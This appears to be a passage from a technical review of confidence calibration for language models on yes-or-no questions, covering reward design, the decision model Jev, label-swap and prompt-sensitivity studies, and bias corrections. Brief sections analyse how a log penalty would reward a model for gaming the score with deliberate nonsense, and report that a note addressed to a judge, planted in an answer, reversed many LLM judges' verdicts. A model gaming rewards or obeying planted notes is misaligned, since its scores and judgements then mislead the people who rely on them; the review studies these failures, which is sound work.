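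p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the chance that its answer is right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the likelier answer. If "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, answering "yes" with confidence 0.7 gets 0.49 on average, while answering "no" with confidence 0.3 gets 0.09. Answering "yes" with confidence 1.0 would get 0.40 on average.

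The reward needs both terms. With the squared error alone, "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3 would both earn −0.21 on average, so training would not favor the more likely answer. On an open-ended question, the model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to two earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

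The logarithmic score is also proper, so it might seem to work just as well in place of the squared error. An honest model would then expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected reward is −0.07 when p, the chance that the answer is right, is 0.6, whereas deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% gets exactly 0. On an open-ended question, the model would therefore score higher by writing nonsense unless its best answer had at least a 65% chance of being right. Awarding more points for right answers lowers this cutoff but never removes it, because near p = 0 the expected logarithmic penalty is larger than any fixed multiple of p. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for other proper scoring rules only if the penalty is bounded.

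The problem disappears when the model must answer "yes" or "no". The expected logarithmic penalty is the same for "yes" at 0.7 as for "no" at 0.3, so the more likely answer still scores 0.4 higher. The problem returns if the model can also write "maybe" and the program always marks that wrong.

### Results inside and outside the training tasks

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence score. The researchers tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other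 datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

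The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the other datasets, the ECE was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but 0.21 is still poor. The AUROC held up much better, at 0.68, so the model had learned something about recognising doubtful answers that applied to new subjects.

On familiar questions, an alternative that takes less compute is to use the token probabilities of a model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, these had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method. Their ECE was 0.36, but a formula fitted to labelled questions might have removed most of that error. The main comparison did not include such a formula. On the other datasets, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60, lower than the method's.

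Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar results. The ECE on maths was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the reward for correctness only, and accuracy was 73% with both. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25 with the new reward and 0.49 with correctness only. In one variant, the model first learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 51% to 44%.

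Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, and it wrote less than half as much text.

None of these sets consisted of yes-or-no questions. The derivation holds for them unchanged, but the size of the improvement may differ.

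### Confidences that the model never tries

A weakness of reinforcement learning for calibration is that a model learns only from what it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the answers stated a confidence below 0.5. If a model almost never writes "40%", training can almost never reinforce that confidence level, even when it would have received a higher reward.

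They show this with the formula for the training step. If the model writes confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the step changes the score behind that value in proportion to

πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average reward).

If the model writes "95%" nearly every time and "60%" once in a thousand answers, the push toward "60%" is multiplied by 0.001, no matter how much better "60%" would be.

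When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with Damani and colleagues' reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted its confidence among a few high values, which is enough to match average confidence to average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

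To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a round of ordinary training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 is still 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, and Cacioli's model learned to state only 5% or 95% from similar targets. The model learns its reasoning only from the right answers. Across 16 sets of maths and general questions, starting with this round improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods tested.

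Models can sometimes learn despite bunched confidences, though. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, but on a different collection of maths problems. Training raised the model's AUROC on maths from 0.51 to 0.76.

### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee had the model state its confidence in its answer, c, and in its reasoning, r. Their reward subtracts a further penalty of a(c − r)² if the answer is right and br² if it is wrong, where a and b are fixed weights. A model should then state high confidence in an answer only when it also has high confidence in its reasoning. They trained three models on maths and tested them on maths and six other datasets.

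| Model | Maths, right: correctness only | Damani reward | RL-ARC | Other sets, ECE: correctness only | Damani reward | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 55% | 57% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 66% | 66% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) | 59% | 52% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

These results confirm that Damani and colleagues' reward improves calibration on unfamiliar questions, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy on maths by seven percentage points. The other sets include StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, but the figures are averages over all six.

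As a side effect of RL-ARC's extra penalty, a model no longer scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. With both weights set to 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general push toward lower confidence, which helps models that start out overconfident but would worsen the calibration of a model that was already calibrated.

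*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the original reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, a model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On medical questions with several acceptable diagnoses, more of this model's answers were right than when a model trained for single answers produced three separate replies. However, its first answer was right less often, at 43% compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The format adds nothing to a yes-or-no question, because the confidence in "no" is one minus the confidence in "yes".

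### Training the probability itself

A decision model outputs the probability of "yes", p, directly instead of writing it as a number, so a training program can calculate how the squared error (p − y)² would change if p rose or fell slightly. Every labelled question therefore moves p in the right direction, even when the model starts at 0.95 and should be at 0.40. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, train a small model this way, using the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. The logarithmic score is safe here because the model can't avoid answering by writing nonsense.

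The best-known decision model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. A program sends it a text or a data record and one or more questions. Jev can choose from up to 255 options, place the text on a scale, or return the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but as Antunes and colleagues point out, it has published neither the method nor the model's design. Outsiders can therefore judge how well the training works only by testing the finished product.

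Jev's numbers are less fine-grained than token probabilities. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that they are rounded to two decimals, so a user can't distinguish 99.6% from 99.99%. In a pilot test, a third of them were exactly 0. *Prism-1* (2026) also found that repeating a multiple-choice question within one request changed Jev's answer in 1.3% of cases.

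*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, treats reading a text generator's token probabilities as one way to build such a model. A fair test of Jev's special training should therefore compare Jev with a language model whose answers are taken from its token probabilities.

### Jev on 37 sets of questions

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent Jev 346,009 requests drawn from 37 public datasets, which cost less than $10. They also read the option probabilities of two open-weight language models on the same requests. The language models did no written reasoning. The table gives the ECE over all answers of each type. For yes-or-no questions, the ECE is calculated from the probability of "yes", so it can show a bias toward "yes".

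| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list (22 datasets) | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| A single yes-or-no question (8 datasets) | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev was best calibrated on the first two types. But combining datasets can hide errors in opposite directions, and three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers to the choice questions. When Deußer and colleagues averaged the ECE over 33 separate datasets, Jev and Qwen were nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.075. So Jev's training has not clearly made its probabilities better than a good language model's, although Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets.

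On single yes-or-no questions, Jev leaned toward "no". Its average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while 51.8% of the answers were "yes". In a small test on recognising malicious instructions hidden in prompts, it raised no false alarms at the usual threshold of 0.5 but missed half of the malicious prompts. Its probabilities still separated malicious prompts from harmless ones very well (AUROC 0.982), so a lower threshold would have caught many more. On BoolQ, with the source passage supplied, Jev was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.043, compared with 87.6% and 0.090 for Qwen.

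When a task asked many yes-or-no questions about the same text, Jev instead gave "yes" too high a probability. One such task asked, for each of 28 emotions, whether a comment expressed it. Across these tasks, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but "yes" was the correct answer to only 4.1% of the questions. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. A user who knows roughly how rare "yes" is could correct for this by shifting the log-odds down.

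Deußer and colleagues instead adjusted the thresholds on UNFAIR-ToS, a test of whether a model can identify which of eight kinds of unfair clause appear in a passage from a website's terms of service. They used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each kind. This raised micro-F1, which combines the share of flagged clauses that are unfair with the share of unfair clauses that the model flags, from 0.50 to 0.75. The same method raised Qwen's score from 0.58 to 0.76, so the labelled examples mattered more than the choice of model.

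Changing the threshold can improve a model's decisions, but it doesn't make the probabilities more accurate. It also requires the model to be good at ranking yes cases above no cases, which AUROC measures. Jev's AUROC was 0.994 on UNFAIR-ToS but 0.784 on a German task about whether contract terms are legally void. On the German task, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the labelled sample, so Jev's F1 stayed at 0.20.

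Results on well-known English test sets also need some caution, because the questions may have been in Jev's training data. On MMLU's exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation than on the rest, although it can't write out a calculation and both language models did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to the questions during training the most plausible explanation.

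### When "yes" is the name of the wrong option

Each option that a program gives Jev has a name and a definition. If the question is whether a person needs to check an automated process, "yes" might be defined as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" as "No human attention is warranted". Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, swapped the two names and left the definitions unchanged. A model that follows the definitions should still choose the same definition and therefore return the other name.

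Jev chose a different definition on 50.5% of questions, while repeating the unchanged question altered only 1.3% of answers. The AUROC for separating true cases from false ones fell from 0.89 to 0.31, which means Jev ranked the cases mostly in reverse, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. With digits or random letters as names, its answers stayed almost the same as in the original version.

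Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, ran the same kind of test on 1,200 questions. Swapping "yes" and "no" changed 32.5% of Jev's choices, compared with about 2% for neutral names such as 0 and 1. They left out questions whose definitions began with "yes" or "no", which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Giving up text output doesn't cause this weakness. In Rafe and Das's test, the swap changed 40% to 49% of answers from two language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B, and 17% from Gemma-4-31B. It changed only 4% to 7% of answers from four of the open decision models, but 91% from Laya, another decision model.

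A company may define an ordinary word in an unusual way, for example by counting a complaint as urgent only if someone is in danger. If the model uses the ordinary meaning, it will give a probability for a different question from the one the company asked. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that deleting every definition left the accuracy of the tested models unchanged, although the definitions were enough on their own when the options were named just A and B. Neutral names are therefore safer when the definitions matter. All of these tests used lists of named options, so Jev's separate format for yes-or-no questions, which returns only the probability of "yes", might behave differently.

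### Better calibration without better selection

A test on medical questions shows that a low calibration error may be of little help to someone deciding which answers to trust. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that stated a probability for each option, on three datasets. MetaMedQA consists of exam questions with six options. PubMedQA asks whether a research abstract supports a "yes", a "no" or a "maybe". DiagnosisArena contains difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses.

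| Test | Right: Jev | GPT-6 Sol | ECE: Jev | GPT-6 Sol | AUROC: Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 75% | 83% | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| PubMedQA | 78% | 78% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.766 | 0.732 |
| DiagnosisArena | 60% | 82% | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.645 | 0.768 |

On the exam questions, Jev had less than half the calibration error of GPT-6 Sol and a better AUROC. But if a user accepts only the more confident half of each model's answers, about 94% are right with either model. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it gave fewer wrong answers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

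Jev's calibration still helps someone who has no labelled questions. Its answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right 93% of the time, which is about as often as they should be if the probabilities are calibrated. GPT-6 Sol's answers above the same threshold were right only 86% of the time. To get the same reliability from GPT-6 Sol, a user would have to find a higher threshold by checking its answers on labelled questions.

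On PubMedQA, the test closest to a yes-or-no question, the two models had the same calibration error. When the evidence was inconclusive and the right answer was "maybe", Jev chose it only 27% of the time and GPT-6 Sol only 25%. On the difficult diagnoses, Jev did worse than GPT-6 Sol on every measure, and when it assigned an answer a probability of at least 0.9, that answer was right only 76% of the time.

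### What giving up text gains and costs

The clearest gains are in speed and price. Rafe and Das measured a typical response time of 0.14 seconds for Jev and a cost of $0.008 per thousand decisions. The same number of decisions cost $0.058 when read from the option probabilities of Qwen3.6-27B, and $0.62 when that model reasoned first. A decision model always returns a usable number, with no text to interpret. Because it writes no reasoning, it also can't reason its way to one conclusion and then report near-certainty in it.

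The missing reasoning is also the main drawback. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models and four language models as judges of other models' answers. In the main task, the judge picked the better of two answers to the same request, a two-way choice like a yes-or-no question. A newer version of Jev had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.019, while the language models ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. But decision models as a class were not better calibrated, since one of them, Clef, had an ECE of 0.132.

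On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, Jev was right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 93% with it. To find out whether reasoning or size explained the difference, Subramanian compared Kev-4B, a small decision model, with a language model of the same size from the same family. Without reasoning, the language model did about as well as Kev-4B on most tests. With reasoning, it scored 84% on JudgeBench, against 68% for Kev-4B, but took about two minutes per judgement instead of less than a second.

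A stronger model can supply the missing reasoning. On JudgeBench, Jev was right 91% of the time when GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer and Jev only had to say, yes or no, whether another answer agreed with it. Choosing the best of 16 answers to a prompt this way took one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev, which cost half a cent in total. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about eight cents and was about as accurate.

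A user also loses any explanation of the answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) warns that bare numbers are easy to over-trust, because a model may be relying on superficial features of the wording. Subramanian found one such problem by adding a note addressed to the judge to the worse of two answers. Among decision models, the note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts, 49% of Mercury-Decide's and none of DReX-Max's. Among language models, it reversed about 2% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts and 77% of a small Qwen model's.

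A general decision model may not be the best choice for someone who asks the same yes-or-no question thousands of times and has labelled examples. Antunes and colleagues note that in Rafe and Das's tests, a classifier trained on each task's own labels was the most accurate model on almost every benchmark that had labels.

Without such labels for training, a program can have a decision model answer first and send only the items it is less confident about to a reasoning model. Subramanian tried this with two decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the reasoning model. On LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows instructions, sending 17% of the items to Opus was enough to match the 91.7% accuracy of Opus alone. On JudgeBench, sending 60% gave 92.3% accuracy, still below the 94.4% of Opus alone.

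## How much the number depends on the way the question is put

Published comparisons disagree about which source of confidence is best. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence. The studies used different models and questions, which could explain the disagreement, but they also used different prompts, and changing the prompt alone can change which source performs best.

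### The same answers under different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the prompt by keeping the answers fixed. Five chat-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered short factual questions from four datasets, which makes 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence, and then measured the probability that the model gave to that same answer after different introductory texts. (For answers of several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.)

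| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than those read after the original prompt. The token probabilities had about the same average expected calibration error (ECE) in both cases, but the errors were in opposite directions. The probabilities averaged 0.15 after the bare question and were mostly too low, whereas they averaged 0.73 after the original prompt and were too high in all 20 combinations.

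Within a single combination, changing the prompt text shifted the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between token and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as large as the average gap after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which source had the lower ECE, and the intervals were narrow enough to rule out chance.

The advantage of stated confidence over token probabilities depended largely on the instruction. Stated confidence had an AUROC 0.15 higher, but when the prompt asked for a short answer without mentioning confidence, token probabilities did better by 0.02. This is probably because a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets little probability even if the model would give the same answer in a sentence.

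A yes-or-no prompt normally requires a one-word answer, which should make it less sensitive to changes in wording. Kim and Kang's multiple-choice version, in which every prompt required a letter, supports this. The average AUROC shift fell to 0.04, and the source with the higher AUROC never changed. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the ECE gap still moved by 0.15 on one dataset and 0.34 on the other. A developer should therefore measure the token probability with the prompt the program will use, and refit any threshold or correction when the prompt changes.

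Small changes of wording matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven models with open-ended questions. They worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, the standard deviation of confidence across the wordings was less than 0.1 for most methods. This doesn't contradict Kim and Kang, because every wording asked for a brief answer.

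But a number can also be steady because it does not depend on the answer. On a set of science questions, stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For P(True), the figure was 0.18. Xia and colleagues also simulated a method that uses only the known difficulty of each question, not the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which is better than many real methods are likely to achieve. No method was best on every measure, and the framework could not include sampled confidence, because that method already relies on comparing repeated answers.

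### Verdict, word and position

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the prompt "Do you approve? Answer yes or no". The answer may reflect a tendency to approve, to say "yes", or to choose the option listed first. Any of these tendencies would raise the probability of "yes", so that probability alone can't distinguish them.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates them by changing one thing at a time. Asking "Do you oppose?" makes "no" the approving answer, and "Answer no or yes" puts "no" first. Let d be the share of approving answers when approval requires "yes", minus the share when it requires "no". An unbiased model has a d of 0. If d₁ is the value with "yes" listed first and d₂ the value with "no" listed first, then

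effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2
effect of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d₁ of −0.91, which means that it nearly always answered "no", both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, so most of the bias was toward "no" and the rest was toward the option listed last.

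This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming something, so the experiment named the options A and B and balanced the letters and their order. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", at −0.08. With neutral letters, it favored the affirmative option by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. A bias toward the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the ordinary version. Swapping the names of Jev's options separates word from meaning in a similar way, and in one test it reversed about half of Jev's choices.

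These were moral dilemmas with no answer key, so it is impossible to count the errors the biases caused. The biases were largest where the model was close to undecided and almost vanished where it strongly favored one answer. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, because it changes probabilities near 0.5 the most. Similar biases probably affect a model's answers to factual questions it is unsure about.

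Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering brought its d₁ most of the way to zero. Another remedy was to have the model state its decision in its own words and let a second model classify the text. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. But a free-text decision has no single token whose probability a program could read, so a user who wants a number has to ask the question repeatedly and count how often the model gives each answer.

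### No common direction

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same, using classification tasks on legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. The table, calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions, shows how often each model rejected the first option ("valid" in this example), whichever word it used.

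| Model | Neutral | "Is it…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

The models did not show acquiescence. Braun concludes that in English they lean toward the word "no", even when "no" means agreement. The "disagree" column makes this doubtful. A "yes" there rejects the claim, and all five models rejected it more often than in the neutral version. Braun compared the number of "no" answers in that column with the number of neutral answers that had the opposite meaning. In all five models, "no" was less common than the neutral answers that had the same meaning. The counts fit a lean toward rejecting the claim better than a lean toward the word "no".

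The neutral version of the question is also an imperfect baseline. Llama 3.1 8B picked the option listed first 86% of the time, which may be a bias. Changing the form of the question raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. Braun found no consistent pattern in German and Polish.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models lean toward answering "no" to yes-or-no questions. The bias was strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Giving the model a source or letting it answer "I don't know" reduced the bias, but having it reason in writing increased it, which did not happen with Sonnet 4.5.

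Other models lean toward "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. It measured bias as accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". Bias ranged from +0.84 to −0.66. Within the Qwen3 family alone, it was +0.84 for the smallest model, −0.57 at 4 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time on both kinds of question. Most of the models had to answer without reasoning, so they would probably do better in normal use.

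The way a question expresses negation had an even larger effect. Average accuracy was 52% when the question began with "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 34% with "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18% because its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. This doesn't necessarily show poor logic, since in English "Is it not correct that he might come?" is often a request for agreement, and "yes" then means that it is correct. "Is it false that…?" avoids the ambiguity, and the models did best with it among the negated forms.

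### Yes to a claim and yes to its negation

Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so a model's probability of "yes" to the claim and its probability of "yes" to the negation should add up to 1. Anyone can check this without knowing the right answer.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran the check on 160 texts with three possible labels each. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They compared Jev with an open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose confidence they read both from the token probability and from the number the model stated.

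| Source | Average sum | Average distance from 1 | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probability | 0.74 | 0.293 | 42% |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 1.05 | 0.122 | 12% |
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 | 7% |

Qwen's token probabilities leaned toward "no", and in 196 pairs they favored "no" for both the claim and its negation. But its stated confidences leaned slightly toward "yes". The direction of a model's bias can therefore depend on how its confidence is measured, and a correction fitted to one measure could make another worse.

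Li and colleagues also asked Qwen whether the label was one of the other two, which means the same as "not X". The token probabilities were again too low, so difficulty with the word "not" doesn't explain Qwen's result.

The distance from 1 also sets a minimum for the error. The true probabilities add up to 1, so if a model's two probabilities add up to 1.20, their errors must add up to at least 0.20. Qwen's token probabilities were therefore off by at least 0.15 on average, whatever the true chances were. For Jev the minimum is 0.03.

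A model's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but passing this test doesn't show that the numbers are good. A model that always gives 0.5 passes, and so does one that gives 0.95 to a false claim and 0.05 to its negation. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's judgments of a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

### Combining the two answers

Suppose a model assigns a probability of a = 0.80 to a claim and b = 0.40 to its negation. There are at least three ways to combine a and b into one number.

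| Method | Formula | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.99 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising | a / (a + b) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Averaging | (a + 1 − b) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Averaging log-odds | average of the log-odds of a and of 1 − b | 0.71 | 0.95 |

In the third method, the log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71.

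Each method makes a different assumption about the bias. Normalising assumes that the bias made both numbers too high by the same factor, here 1.2. Averaging assumes that it added the same amount to both, here 0.10. Averaging the log-odds assumes that it added the same amount to both log-odds, here 0.49. This last method is a version of the shift term in Platt scaling, but it needs no labelled questions. The choice of method hardly matters for 0.80 and 0.40 but matters a lot near 0 and 1, and finding out which assumption suits a given model requires questions with known answers.

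None of the three methods removes ordinary overconfidence. If the right probability is 0.70 and the model gives 0.90 to the claim and 0.10 to its negation, all three return 0.90.

### Measuring the lean with an empty question

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) proposed another way to estimate a bias without labels, called contextual calibration. The program puts meaningless text such as "N/A" where the question would go and records the probability of each answer. For a real question, it divides each answer's probability by the one recorded for that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

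For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30 when the input is "N/A", and 0.80 and 0.20 when it is a real question. Dividing the second pair by the first gives 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 and 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.63 and 0.37. This is the same as subtracting ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85, from the log-odds of "yes". The correction is again a constant shift, but this time it is the same for all questions.

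The correction made the models of the time much more accurate. On a test of sorting news stories by topic, the accuracy of a model with 175 billion parameters rose from 44% to 74% with no solved examples in the prompt, and from 61% to 86% with four. The test didn't use yes-or-no questions, and it measured accuracy rather than calibration, but the correction can change an answer only by changing the probabilities.

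Estimating a model's bias from a meaningless question assumes that each answer to that question deserves equal probability. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found a case where this assumption fails. When a task asks whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", the two texts match, and the model leans toward "yes". The estimate then includes a bias that real questions don't have. Batch Calibration instead uses the average probabilities over a batch of real questions. But if "yes" is the right answer to only 10% of the batch, removing the lean toward "no" would remove correct information.

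Researchers have mostly studied such corrections on models smaller than today's best. *RBCorr* (2026), for example, covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still need similar corrections.

### DINCO with only one alternative

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model may accept several incompatible claims about something it knows little about. If it has no idea when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born, it may give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990 when asked about each year separately. Their method, DINCO, has the model produce alternative answers, rates each one in a separate request, and divides by the total:

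normalised confidence = c / max(1, c + Σ wᵢdᵢ).

Here c is the confidence in the original answer, dᵢ is the confidence in alternative i, and wᵢ is a weight that shrinks if the alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. DINCO then averages the result with sampled confidence.

On trivia questions, P(True) from Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.240. Normalising lowered it to 0.171, and averaging with agreement among five samples lowered it to 0.097. AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.879. Agreement alone had an ECE of 0.236 with ten samples, and even with a hundred it did not match the combined score. The method is less convincing for services that return only text. With GPT-4.1 on harder questions, the text-only version had a lower ECE than agreement (0.161 against 0.220) but also a much lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750).

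Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested short answers and biographies. For a yes-or-no question, the only alternative is the negation, which fully contradicts the claim, so its weight should be 1. With 0.80 and 0.40, the formula gives

0.80 / max(1, 0.80 + 0.40) = 0.67,

the same as simple normalising. If 17 of 20 sampled answers are "yes", averaging 0.67 with 0.85 gives a final confidence of 0.76.

The two methods differ when the total is below 1. If the model gives the claim 0.30 and its negation 0.20, DINCO's formula leaves the claim at 0.30, while simple normalising raises it to 0.60. Leaving it at 0.30 makes sense on open-ended questions, where all the listed answers may be wrong, but a claim and its negation can't both be wrong. A yes-or-no version should therefore drop the "max", especially for a model like Qwen3.8-27B, whose token probabilities often favored "no" for both.

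Adding up a model's confidence across alternative answers also helps less with yes-or-no questions. A wrong answer to an open-ended question may have four or five plausible alternatives, and a high total across them shows that the model doesn't know the answer. A yes-or-no answer has only one alternative, and a model that firmly accepts a false claim will usually reject its negation, so the total won't reveal the error.

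### An experiment that would settle the comparison

Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed, but they used short-answer questions. Li and colleagues negated their claims, but they measured only whether the confidence numbers were consistent with each other. The study of moral dilemmas separated the effects of word, position and verdict, but its questions have no right answers. A decisive test would combine the three designs on factual yes-or-no questions with verified answers, written recently enough that the models can't have seen them in training.

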